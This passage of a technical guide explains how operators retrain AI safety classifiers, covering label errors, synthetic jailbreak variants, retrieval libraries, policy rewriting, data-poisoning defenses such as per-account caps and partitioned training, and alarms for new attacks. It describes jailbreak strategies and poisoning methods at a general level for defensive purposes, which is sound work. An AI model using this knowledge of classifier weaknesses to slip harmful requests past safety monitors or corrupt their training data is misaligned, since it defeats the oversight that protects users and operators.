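This rises with *h*, so more dangerous types still get more harmful labels. With enough data, the classifier can rank exchanges in the same order as it would with perfect labels. Even if 42% of the positive labels were false, the classifier would then mainly need more examples. Its scores would still be off, because a completely harmless type would score about 5% instead of zero, so the operator should set the threshold using carefully checked exchanges.

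Reviewer errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one type of exchange than when they are random. Suppose 500 of the 9,999 daily false alarms come from security testers who phrase their requests alike. If reviewers make their 500 mistakes at random, they mislabel about 25 of these requests, and the classifier learns that such requests are nearly always harmless. If they misread the policy and mislabel only these 500 requests, their overall error rate is still 5%, but the classifier learns to flag security testers' requests.

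Reviewers can also miss every attack of one kind. If they recognize 90% of flagged attacks, they label the other 78 a day as harmless. Those 78 could include all 20 flagged attacks from family B, either because reviewers don't know the technique or because the attackers wrote them to look innocent. The next classifier would then be trained on 20 family B attacks a day labeled harmless and none labeled harmful.

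Epping and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers learn most of this kind of bias. When they trained image classifiers on the yes-or-no labels that missed 28% of cancer cells, the classifiers missed 24%. With the 20% gold images, classifiers trained on the corrected probabilities missed the fewest cancer cells.

Collecting more labels under the same instructions won't remove an error that reviewers share, and an average error rate over the whole queue can hide it. Gold items can reveal it if they cover each category of harm and the common kinds of harmless request, and if the operator checks the error rate for each separately. Once the operator finds the faulty rule, it has to correct the instructions and relabel the old examples, because every later classifier trained on them will learn the same mistake.

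## How to turn labels into a better classifier

After a month, accurate reviewers in the running example would have labeled 23,400 attacks and about 300,000 harmless exchanges. If engineers trained on these labels unchanged, the next classifier would learn mostly about family A and very little about ordinary traffic. Before training, they have to decide which examples to keep, what to add, and how much weight to give each one.

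### Building the training set

People share popular jailbreaks online, so many flagged attacks are near-copies of each other. Suppose 15,000 of the 22,800 attacks from family A are near-copies of one prompt. Engineers can keep 200 of the most varied copies and drop the rest, because the classifier would learn almost nothing new from them. They also have to put all the copies they keep in either the training data or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier could pass the test by memorizing the prompt.

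That leaves 8,000 attacks from A and 600 from B, a ratio of 13 to 1. Capping A at 2,400 would reduce the ratio to 4 to 1, which matches the traffic. Engineers could instead keep all 8,000 and count each example from B several times. Neither method adds variety to B, whose 600 examples are still the ones that were easiest for the old classifier to catch.

The training set also needs harmless examples that resemble attacks. A classifier trained only on attacks and everyday chat could do well by flagging every mention of a toxin. The 300,000 false alarms can serve as these examples, and language models can write more. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this for a small classifier that protects its customers' AI systems. When the classifier missed requests for help with gambling, Sangfor's system had language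 models write about 2,000 such requests and 2,000 harmless ones, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. Because both sets were about gambling, the classifier couldn't rely on the topic alone.

Next, the system runs the current classifier on each new example eight times. It counts an example as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. Ming and colleagues found that training on the hard examples alone did worse in both cases they tested, gambling and a type of role-play jailbreak.

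| New examples used | Gambling: recall | Gambling: false positive rate | Role-play: recall | Role-play: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old classifier) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard ones only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard ones and some easy ones | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The last row shows Sangfor's method, which keeps every hard example and a smaller number of easy ones, with proportionally more from whichever label the classifier already handles better. The results are about as good as with all 4,000 examples, so the main benefit is a smaller training set (2,740 new examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play).

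Size matters because Sangfor's system never discards old threats. In each round, it trains a fresh model from the same base on everything it has kept. Ming and colleagues report F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall and are low if either is low. The score on the first new threat fell only from 96.7 in the first round to 96.2 in the sixth. The final classifier scored higher than the original on five of six general safety benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the other.

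Continuing to train the existing classifier takes less compute than starting over, but the classifier may forget older attacks. Mixing in a little old data, known as replay, could prevent most of this forgetting. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested replay on models trained to solve reasoning problems. After further training on other material, a model that had been trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost 13.1 percentage points more accuracy than a model trained on them once. When old examples made up 6.25% of each training batch, the gap shrank to 1.1 points. In a harsher test, replay cut the loss from 36.1 points to 3.8. Safety classifiers may behave differently, but the greater forgetting after repeated training is another reason to remove duplicates.

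Engineers also have to decide how much weight to give each example. Inverse-probability weights, as used in the audits, would make the training set resemble the full traffic, but attacks would then make up only about 0.01% of the total weight, and a classifier could be 99.99% accurate by calling everything harmless. One missed attack from the random part of the earlier audit would also count as 1,250 exchanges, more than all 780 attacks that the classifier flags in a day. Capping the weights limits the influence of any single example, but the training set then matches the traffic less closely.

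A common alternative is to train on equal numbers of attacks and randomly chosen harmless exchanges, then correct the scores afterwards:

odds in real traffic = odds in the balanced set × 1/9,999.

The factor 1/9,999 is the ratio of attacks to harmless exchanges in the example. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in the balanced set but only 1 to 101 in real traffic, or about a 1% chance of harm. This correction fails if the harmless half contains many lookalikes, because that half is no longer a random sample. The operator then has to set the threshold by running the new classifier on real traffic.

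### Why flagged cases alone aren't enough

A classifier trained only on reviewed flags learns to separate flagged attacks from flagged false alarms, but it has to separate attacks from all other traffic. Clues that work for one task can fail at the other. Suppose the two features that matter in a prompt are whether it names a toxin and whether it asks for exact amounts.

| | Names a toxin | Asks for exact amounts |
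|---|---|---|
| Flagged attacks | 90% | 80% |
| Flagged harmless exchanges | 90% | 10% |
| All harmless exchanges | 0.2% | 2% |

Among the flagged exchanges, toxin names appear equally often in attacks and false alarms, so they don't help the classifier distinguish the two. A request for exact amounts multiplies the odds of harm by eight. A classifier trained on this data would therefore ignore toxin names and rely on requests for amounts. In the full traffic, however, naming a toxin multiplies the odds of harm by 450, and 2% of harmless exchanges include a request for amounts. The classifier might flag 200,000 of these harmless exchanges a day, including recipes and questions about medicine doses.

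Flagged cases are suitable for training a second-stage classifier that classifies only what the first stage flags, like the one in Anthropic's cascade. But a second stage can't catch anything the first stage missed.

A classifier that screens everything also needs examples of ordinary traffic. An operator with permission to use unflagged exchanges can take a random sample and label it all harmless without reading it. About one in 45,000 unflagged exchanges is an attack, so a daily sample of 100,000 would contain about two mislabeled attacks. Using all the unflagged traffic would be a mistake, because the training data would then contain 180 family B attacks labeled harmless for every 20 labeled harmful.

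Banks face a similar problem with card fraud. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and record which transactions were fraudulent. These labels arrive quickly but cover only suspicious cases. The other transactions get their labels later, perhaps after a month, when customers have disputed some charges and the bank assumes the rest were genuine.

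Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on each kind of label and average the two scores. In tests on more than 75 million transactions, this worked better than training one classifier on both kinds together. They also tried a standard correction that gives more weight to the alerts that most resemble ordinary transactions, but it was not effective on the investigators' labels, probably because reweighting alerts can't supply the kinds of ordinary transaction that rarely trigger one.

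### Synthetic variants

An operator may have only one or two examples of a new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make more, called "jailbreak proliferation". A language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and writes new prompts that use the same strategy to request other kinds of harm.

They tested it on six attack strategies, such as rewording a request until it works, encoding it, or approaching it gradually over several turns. For each strategy, the model made 1,000 attempts at writing a variant. Five defenses then used the results:

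- A language model wrote text patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocked any prompt containing one.
- The researchers fine-tuned the classifier that screens users' prompts.
- A simple statistical model learned to recognize attacks from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning.
- The classifier saw the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt.
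- The system added a sentence to each user's prompt to counteract possible attacks.

Fine-tuning did best. With just one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they took a familiar form and more than 15 when they took an altered one. The text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar forms by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse on altered ones.

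Varied training examples made the classifier much better at stopping attacks. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it on repeated copies of the observed attacks instead of synthetic variants, keeping the training set the same size, 12% of attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each attack strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut the success rate by roughly 40%, though it didn't fall steadily from one model to the next.

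In the running example, the classifier already flags 20 attacks from family B a day, compared with the single example used in this experiment. If a 15-fold reduction carried over to the family B attacks the classifier misses, the number missed would fall from 180 a day to 12. But someone would first have to notice that the 20 flagged attacks share a technique, and the missed attacks might differ from the flagged ones more than the altered attacks in the experiment differed from the originals.

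All five defenses made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though fine-tuning increased these refusals the least. After fine-tuning, the researchers reset the threshold so that the system refused the same share of its training prompts as before. The fine-tuned classifier therefore caught more attacks because it recognized them better, not simply because it was stricter.

The harmless prompts in the test were fairly easy to classify, though. They came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, after filters had removed inappropriate content, so few would have looked much like attacks. The classifier had also trained on other prompts from the same collection. A biologist with an unusual question might be wrongly flagged more often than the averages suggest.

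Some variants also contain no harmful request. One that was meant to be a request for a bomb became a question about how to make a device that warns a community of an emergency. If such a prompt is labeled an attack in the training data, the classifier learns to flag innocent requests, and a misleading original can spoil all the variants made from it. Peng and colleagues gave two examples of these failures and said there were many, but didn't report a rate. Sangfor's system uses a language model to check every synthetic example against a description of the particular threat, because a general test for harm can't reliably separate attacks from their lookalikes.

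### Anthropic's test on later attacks

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test of this method on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teamers. The company split the prompts by date, generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the results. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date is a better test than splitting at random, which would have put near-copies from the same red-teaming session in both halves. It also resembles the operator's task of using past attacks to stop future ones. But the later attacks came from people who were trying to beat the old classifier. Real attackers would see what the new one blocked and try something else, so the reduction might not last.

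Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one to two hours, but deployment sometimes took days, so faster training would hardly shorten the response on that schedule. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while attacks that required a new kind of defense could take weeks or months to address.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. It blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%, probably because it had become more likely to flag biology in general. Anthropic suggested adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data, which it thought would probably help.

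An operator could easily overlook a change like this in its overall figures. If 10,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges in the running example were harmless questions of this kind, the classifier would block 2,150 of them instead of 1,790. The overall false positive rate would rise only from 0.100% to 0.104%. The operator would have to track advanced biology separately to see that blocks on these questions had risen by a fifth.

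### Four ways to apply a correction

An operator may be able to correct a known weakness without retraining the classifier, depending on how it works.

| Method | Typical time | Attacks it reaches | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Minutes | Those that score just below it | More false alarms on every topic |
| Adding examples to a library | Minutes to hours | Those similar to the new examples | May add blocks more easily than it removes them |
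| Rewriting the policy text | Hours | Those the model can recognize from a description | Changed verdicts on other cases, and high computing costs |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | The same attack in new and moderately altered forms | Forgetting, and more blocks on similar harmless requests |

Lowering the threshold needs no new examples, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks exchanges. Suppose a lower threshold doubles the false positive rate to 0.2%, raises recall on family A from 95% to 97%, and raises recall on family B from 10% to 15%. The classifier would catch 26 more attacks a day but raise 9,999 more false alarms, or about 385 for each additional attack caught. It would still miss most of family B. A lower threshold makes most sense as a temporary measure against an attack that already scores close to the old threshold.

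A retrieval library lets a classifier look up similar past cases before it decides. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that finds the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones, then shows all four to the classifier with the new prompt. On a dataset of image requests unlike those the classifier had trained on, the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised this to 0.791 without retraining, but inserting extra punctuation into the prompts lowered it to 0.318.

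False alarms may be harder to correct this way than missed harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library to see whether the classifier would follow the new labels. It changed 99.5% of its correct "safe" verdicts to "unsafe", but only 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". They suspect that the underlying language model's safety training made it less likely to call harmful prompts safe. An operator that adds harmless examples to reduce false alarms should therefore check whether the verdicts change.

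*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this reluctance by taking a vote among stored cases. The system, built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, compares each new post with 40,000 stored cases and finds the 16 most similar. A case's label counts as a vote only if the case is similar enough to the post. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases, and the votes change with them in either direction. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post. This is a sensible way to handle new kinds of posts, but if 1% of the traffic in the running example matched nothing, reviewers would get another 100,000 exchanges a day.

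The same idea can protect the language model itself. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) cut the average success rate of new attacks to below 10% by showing models four examples of how to refuse an attack. For two of three attacks, storing 8 to 16 examples was enough for the system to retrieve them almost every time, even from a library of 50,000. But the system can't retrieve examples of an attack if none are stored, and Ming and colleagues argue that methods based on stored attacks generalize poorly to variants.

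Some classifiers are language models that read the written policy each time they judge an exchange, so the operator can correct them by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models and an internal one, Safety Reasoner, whose policies OpenAI can update faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches.

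To save computation, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates. Rewriting the policy can't help with attacks that the small classifiers never pass on, so most of family B would go undetected in a system like this.

Better policy wording can produce moderate gains. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), an automated method for drafting policies raised one model's average F1 score from 0.752 to 0.792 and another's from 0.810 to 0.831. Labels can also guide the rewriting. *From Errors to Rules* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model classifies 20 labeled examples at a time and uses its mistakes to rewrite its instructions. The procedure then measures each new version's accuracy on separate examples.

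Checks like this are necessary because a new rule can affect cases its author never considered. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), which covers disease labeling in medical texts, revised guidelines fixed many of the errors they targeted but introduced new ones. Lu and colleagues likewise warn that small changes in a policy's wording can alter verdicts on the same content.

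Fine-tuning takes the most preparation. A typical round at Sangfor takes 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and collect examples, five to write synthetic data, three to check it, and six to train. Some rounds need eight more hours of corrective training. The manual process that Sangfor used before took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the new system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed on attacks in a less widely used language, because the models that write its synthetic data are weak in such languages.

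Adjusting only a small part of a classifier can make updates faster. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this when a new attack appears. Its classifier typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two update steps, and its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed around 85%. When Ming and colleagues gave this method the same synthetic data as their own, it scored between 86 and 94 on four new threats, while Sangfor's final classifier scored between 96 and 98. They attribute the gap to AdaptiveGuard's lighter training, but they developed Sangfor's classifier.

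Operators can also make quick corrections while they prepare slower ones, such as retraining. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. An operator facing a new attack could similarly lower its classifier's threshold or add examples to its library on the first day, then reverse those changes once a retrained classifier is ready.

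## How to keep attackers from corrupting the training data

Retraining relies on examples written by users, some of whom are attackers. Researchers call it "poisoning" when someone submits inputs to corrupt training data. Anyone with an account can try it, without access to the company's internal systems, because flagged prompts can end up in the next classifier's training set.

Human review makes the training data harder to corrupt, because the attacker writes the text but doesn't choose the label. Correct labels don't fully protect a classifier, though, because what it learns also depends on which examples it is trained on. In the earlier example of toxin names, every label was correct, but the classifier still learned to ignore a useful clue.

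### What attackers want and how it shows

An attacker may want the next classifier to block a kind of harmless request, such as questions about a competitor's product. Widespread false alarms can also help people with harmful requests. If poisoning doubled the false positive rate in the running example, the operator would need 70 reviewers instead of 36 and might raise the threshold to cope, which would let more attacks through.

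The other aim is to make the classifier miss harmful requests, either a whole category or only those with a feature the attacker knows about. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory tests on an open classifier that corrupting about 1% of the training data could cause either kind of error.

A larger training set may not protect against corrupted data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of very different sizes and found that the number of corrupted documents needed for an attack to succeed stayed roughly constant as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. If it also applies to safety classifiers, an operator can't assume that a small percentage of bad data is harmless.

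If poisoned data has taught the classifier to block harmless messages, blocks and complaints on one subject would jump after retraining, perhaps with almost no change in the overall false positive rate. Poisoning that makes the classifier miss attacks is harder to detect, because missed attacks produce no flags. The best sign would be a drop in flags for some category while audits and bounty hunters keep finding attacks of that kind. In both cases, the operator might also find a burst of similar examples from new accounts in the weeks before the retraining.

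None of this proves that anyone intended harm, since Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked more biology questions without any poisoning, as described earlier. But the operator can remove the examples responsible without knowing why someone sent them.

### The precedent in email

Email providers have dealt with this problem for years, because their spam filters learn from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". In 2010, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and hiring people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*).

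Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. He also describes people using feedback tools against legitimate content to hurt a competitor or take revenge. He advises assuming that someone will abuse any feedback mechanism and never letting a report trigger a penalty directly.

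Spam voting is an imperfect comparison for AI safety classifiers because a "not spam" vote is itself a label, whereas a reviewer labels each flagged prompt. The closest equivalent at an AI company is a user's report that a block was mistaken. If these reports go to reviewers as cases to check, an organized group can waste the reviewers' time but can't label the data itself.

### Recording where each example came from

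When an exchange enters the pipeline, the operator's first defense is to record which account sent it and when, which classifier version flagged it, and who labeled it. Attackers control what they write, but they can't easily change these facts. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to credit card fraud, where a criminal can misreport a transaction but can't change the account it was posted to.

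The company also needs to preserve the record of each training example's origin through later steps. A synthetic variant should carry the account and date of the original attack, so that the company can find the variant if it later distrusts the original. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps training examples longer, it needs to keep some form of the origin record with the examples, such as a scrambled account number.

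*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), a paper from Microsoft Research, adds cryptographic protection to these records so the operator can tell whether someone has altered the training data, the software or the test set. This protects against tampering inside the company, but an example that was already misleading when it arrived will pass the check.

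Good records also help after an attack has succeeded. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes tracing a classifier's wrong decision back to the training examples that caused it and then using the logs to find where those examples came from.

### Limiting the influence of one source

In the running example, reviewers confirm 5,460 attacks a week. If one account sent 300 of them, it would supply 5.5% of the week's positive examples. With a cap of five examples per account, its share would fall to about 0.1% (5 of 5,165).

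The cap matters most in categories with little data. A set of 300 examples would be only 0.4% of the week's 70,000 harmless labels, but five examples would be 3.6% of the 140 labeled for attack family B each week. The operator should therefore check each account's share within every category as well as overall.

A cap also discards real attacks, though many of the 295 dropped examples would probably be near-copies. Bursztein suggests instead giving an account's examples less weight the more of them there are. If the second example counted as a half, the third as a third, and so on, all 300 would count as about six. Synthetic variants should count toward the same limit, because otherwise five originals with 20 variants each would add 100 examples to the training set.

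Sixty coordinated accounts with five examples each would defeat the cap. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. At those prices, verifying 60 accounts would cost $16 or less. The article attributes Japan's higher price of $4.93 to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. An AI company can raise the cost by requiring a payment method, but determined groups will still get accounts.

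Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. They weren't trying to poison training data, but a network of that size could send 100,000 examples under a cap of five per account.

The cap therefore has to apply to groups of linked accounts too. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and synchronized timing among the accounts in one campaign. Email providers have used similar evidence. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Spam or ham?*, 2011) grouped accounts at a large web mail provider using four months of votes. They identified 1.1 million accounts that might have been casting fraudulent "not spam" votes, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

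If the operator in the example recognized the 60 accounts as one group and capped the group at five, their share would drop back to 0.1%. Grouping an innocent user by mistake would do limited harm, because that user would only have less influence on the next classifier. The operator should be more careful before using the same evidence to close accounts.

### Holding new data before use

Some groups of accounts become recognizable only after a few days or weeks. An operator can hold new examples back from training until its investigators have had time to look for links between accounts, then drop any examples from accounts it has since closed.

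The delay lets more attacks through when attackers change methods. In the earlier shift to family B, holding the new examples for two weeks would let through about 3,570 of the extra attacks, assuming retraining would have stopped them all. The operator can reduce this number by using fresh examples at once in an easily reversed correction, such as a retrieval library, and adding them to the permanent training set later. Examples from the operator's own red-teamers don't need the same delay.

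*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses the dates of training examples to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many examples are corrupted. They point out that one attacker can pose as many users, so a limit on the number of corrupted examples may be of little use, but an attacker who starts today can't create an example with last year's date.

Their method trains a new model each period on recent data and takes a majority vote among the latest models. Suppose a classifier combines 12 monthly models, and an attack began within the last three months. Only the three newest models could have learned from it. If the other nine vote 7 to 2 that an exchange is harmful, the final vote will be at least 7 to 5 for harmful, however many examples the attacker sent.

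The same rule slows the response to real changes. When a new jailbreak appears, only the newest model has trained on it, and it could take seven months before most of the 12 have. Wang and Feizi tested on news headlines, where old models may stay useful for longer than they would against jailbreaks. For a safety classifier, it would make more sense to use the older models to check the newest one and have people review the cases where they disagree.

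### Checking the synthetic variants

Variants of a correctly labeled attack can be harmless even without tampering, or they can share some odd feature. An operator that checks only the original attacks will miss both problems.

People can't read every variant, but they are more likely to catch a faulty batch if they read one variant from each original than if they sample at random. Suppose 200 originals produce 20 variants each, and all 20 from one original are faulty. A random sample of 200 of the 4,000 variants has a 36% chance of missing them all. Reading one variant from each original takes the same work and is certain to include a faulty one. If only half of that original's variants were faulty, reading one from each original would find the problem half the time, and reading two would find it 76% of the time.

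The reviewer should judge whether the variant itself asks for something harmful, without seeing the label it inherited from the original. Reading all of an original's variants side by side can reveal a repeated name, phrase or format that has nothing to do with the harm. A second language model can screen the variants that people don't read, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

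### Training with and without a suspect batch

If a batch still looks suspicious, the operator can train one classifier with it and one without it, then compare them. Baracaldo and colleagues do this systematically. They group the data by source, remove one group at a time, and permanently drop a group if the classifier does better on trusted examples without it.

In one simulation, 10 honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned. Without a defense, the poisoning reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The defense began to help once its trusted set had 120 examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing exactly the poisoned points.

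In another test, where 10% of the devices were compromised, filtering lowered accuracy to 83.4%, from 85.8% without any defense, probably because it removed good data. In a different setting, it stopped helping once attackers controlled half the devices. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that sources act independently, so they didn't test groups that work together.

An operator without trusted examples can test on part of the collected data, but must exclude the source under examination from the test. In a small simulation, removing a poisoned source from training seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78% when the test still included that source's data, but raised accuracy from 82% to 93% when the test excluded it.

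A trusted set can contain bad data. *SAGE* (2026), which covers image classifiers, reports that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than a random baseline. It also reports that methods that don't use trusted examples, and instead look for outliers or clusters, tend to throw away a lot of clean data. That would be a serious problem for a safety classifier, because examples of a new kind of attack are also outliers.

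A general test set may miss a change that affects only one subject. The operator should therefore run the classifiers trained with and without the suspect batch on the same recent traffic and look at the exchanges where they disagree. Suppose the classifier trained with the batch flags 60 more exchanges per million. That hardly changes the overall flag rate, but if 50 of the 60 mention the same product, the operator should examine the batch more closely. Two classifiers can also disagree by chance, so the operator should first train twice on identical data to see how much disagreement is normal.

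Testing 50 suspect groups one after another would take more than a day at the speed of Anthropic's retraining experiment. Such testing is practical for groups but not for every account.

### Training on separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds even if nobody notices the bad data. The method assigns each training example to one of several separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example. It trains one classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on each new case.

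An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 40 to 10 that an exchange is harmful. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so 14 inserted examples could at worst make it 26 to 24. If a tie would go against the current result, the general rule is

guaranteed number = (winning votes − losing votes − 1)/2, rounded down.

Here that gives 29/2, which rounds down to 14. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of classifiers.

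The drawback is that each classifier learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. The table also shows a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted in that case, every classifier can learn from all of them without their labels.

| Parts | Accuracy | Median guarantee | Accuracy when only labels can change | Median guarantee |
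|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 examples | 90.9% | 25 labels |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 examples | 90.3% | 124 labels |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 labels |

The second version is much more accurate, but it would protect better against a dishonest reviewer than against attackers who use an AI service. Those attackers write the text but don't choose the labels.

Splitting the data would hurt detection of rare attacks most. With 50 parts, each classifier in the running example would get about 109 positive examples a week, including fewer than three from family B. The classifiers would often disagree about such attacks, and a close vote gives almost no guarantee against poisoning. The loss might be smaller than with images if the operator starts from a language model that can learn from few examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is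 right, using this method with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

A guarantee that covers only 14 examples is weak when one account can send 300. The operator can strengthen it by putting all of an account's examples, and every variant made from them, in the same part of the training data. The guarantee then covers 14 accounts, however many examples each one sends. The 60 coordinated accounts would still exceed it unless the operator recognized them as a group.

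Training 50 classifiers, each on a fiftieth of the data, can take little more computation than training one on all of it. But all 50 must score every exchange, which means 500 million scores a day in the running example. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied the same approach to language models and also found that the main computational burden came from running them. Fine-tuning only part of each model made the models faster but weakened the guarantee.

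Linear probes could greatly reduce the computation this requires. Under the earlier estimate for Gemma 3 27B, 50 probes would need about 19 million operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a single small classifier. Another option is to use fewer parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from few parts by analyzing how changed labels affect each classifier, but its method covers only corrupted labels and very wide neural networks.

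### How real the threat is

Poisoning of deployed email filters is well documented, though Microsoft's account describes allegations in a lawsuit. There seems to be no public report of a real poisoning attack on safety classifiers for AI models. Anthropic sorted the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, and poisoning wasn't one of them. This is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because the company published only selected cases and successful poisoning might look like an ordinary drop in accuracy.

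The laboratory results show what can happen once bad examples are in the training set, but they are weaker evidence of how many would get past a particular company's reviewers, duplicate removal and caps. Attackers also don't know exactly how the company builds its training set, and they may not be able to tell whether an attempt worked.

Laboratory tests of defenses have a similar weakness, since an attacker who knows about a defense can adapt to it. The survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that most defenses work against only one kind of attack. Partitioned training is an exception because its guarantee covers any kind of inserted example, but only a small number of them. On CIFAR-10, nine examples are about 0.02% of the training data, far less than the 1% in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

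This method may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Ghitu and Wicker found that it reduced the success rate of practical attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Even so, most operators should probably start with origin records, caps on linked accounts and checks on variants, which require few resources and also help to find honest mistakes.

An operator can measure these defenses by adding marked test examples to a copy of its pipeline. If the operator spreads 300 of them across 60 linked test accounts and 280 reach the training set, the cap on linked accounts isn't working.

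## How to keep up with changing attacks

Even a classifier trained on correct labels loses accuracy as traffic changes, and the right response depends on what has changed.

Sometimes ordinary use changes while the attacks stay the same. Suppose a new school year brings the company in the running example another 200,000 harmless chemistry questions a day, and the classifier flags 1% of them. False alarms rise from 9,999 to about 12,000 a day. The operator can reset the threshold on recent traffic, as with the mismatched thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. It can also add harmless chemistry questions to the training data.

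Known attacks also gain and lose popularity. The classifier's recall on each attack stays the same, but its overall recall changes with the mix of attacks, as in the earlier shift from family A to family B. If the classifier already catches the attack that is spreading, the operator doesn't need to retrain it.

The hardest change to handle comes from attackers who adapt to the classifier. If people who use family A reword their prompts until they get through, recall on family A falls. A test on older examples of A won't show the drop, so the operator needs examples of the reworded prompts.

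### Recognizing a new attack

An alarm that goes off at every change would not distinguish a new attack from the return of an old one. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, describe an alarm called Persist-3 that tries to make this distinction. It measures how far each prompt's internal activations lie from those of every known attack method. It then computes *p*, roughly the share of a method's stored examples that lie at least as far out. For each method,

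evidence against the method = average of −ln(*p*) over the last ten prompts.

This average is about 1 when the method fits and rises when it doesn't. The Persist-3 alarm goes off only if the evidence against even the best-fitting method stays above a threshold three times in a row. When attackers switch between known methods, the new method soon fits, so the alarm should stay silent.

In tests, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unfamiliar attack sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%, but old attacks can keep influencing it after the attacks change. Adding either one to an existing jailbreak detector raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks it caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. These tests used streams of attacks from one source at a time, but the flagged traffic in the running example mixes two families, with about thirteen false alarms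 per attack. An operator would therefore probably have to run the alarm only on confirmed attacks, separately for each account.

Sangfor's system searches all the traffic it screens for conversations unlike its training data. According to Ming and colleagues, it computes each conversation's average distance from the ten most similar training examples and keeps the conversations that are unusually far away. It then groups them, and staff examine any group of at least 30 to decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change or noise. The 180 missed attacks a day from family B could form such a group within hours, but only if they resemble each other and differ from the training data. An attack sent once a day would take a month to reach 30.

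Systems that detect only unusual wording can miss new topics. Yang and colleagues found that AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks from ten methods as unfamiliar. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text, it flagged nothing as unfamiliar and so never updated.

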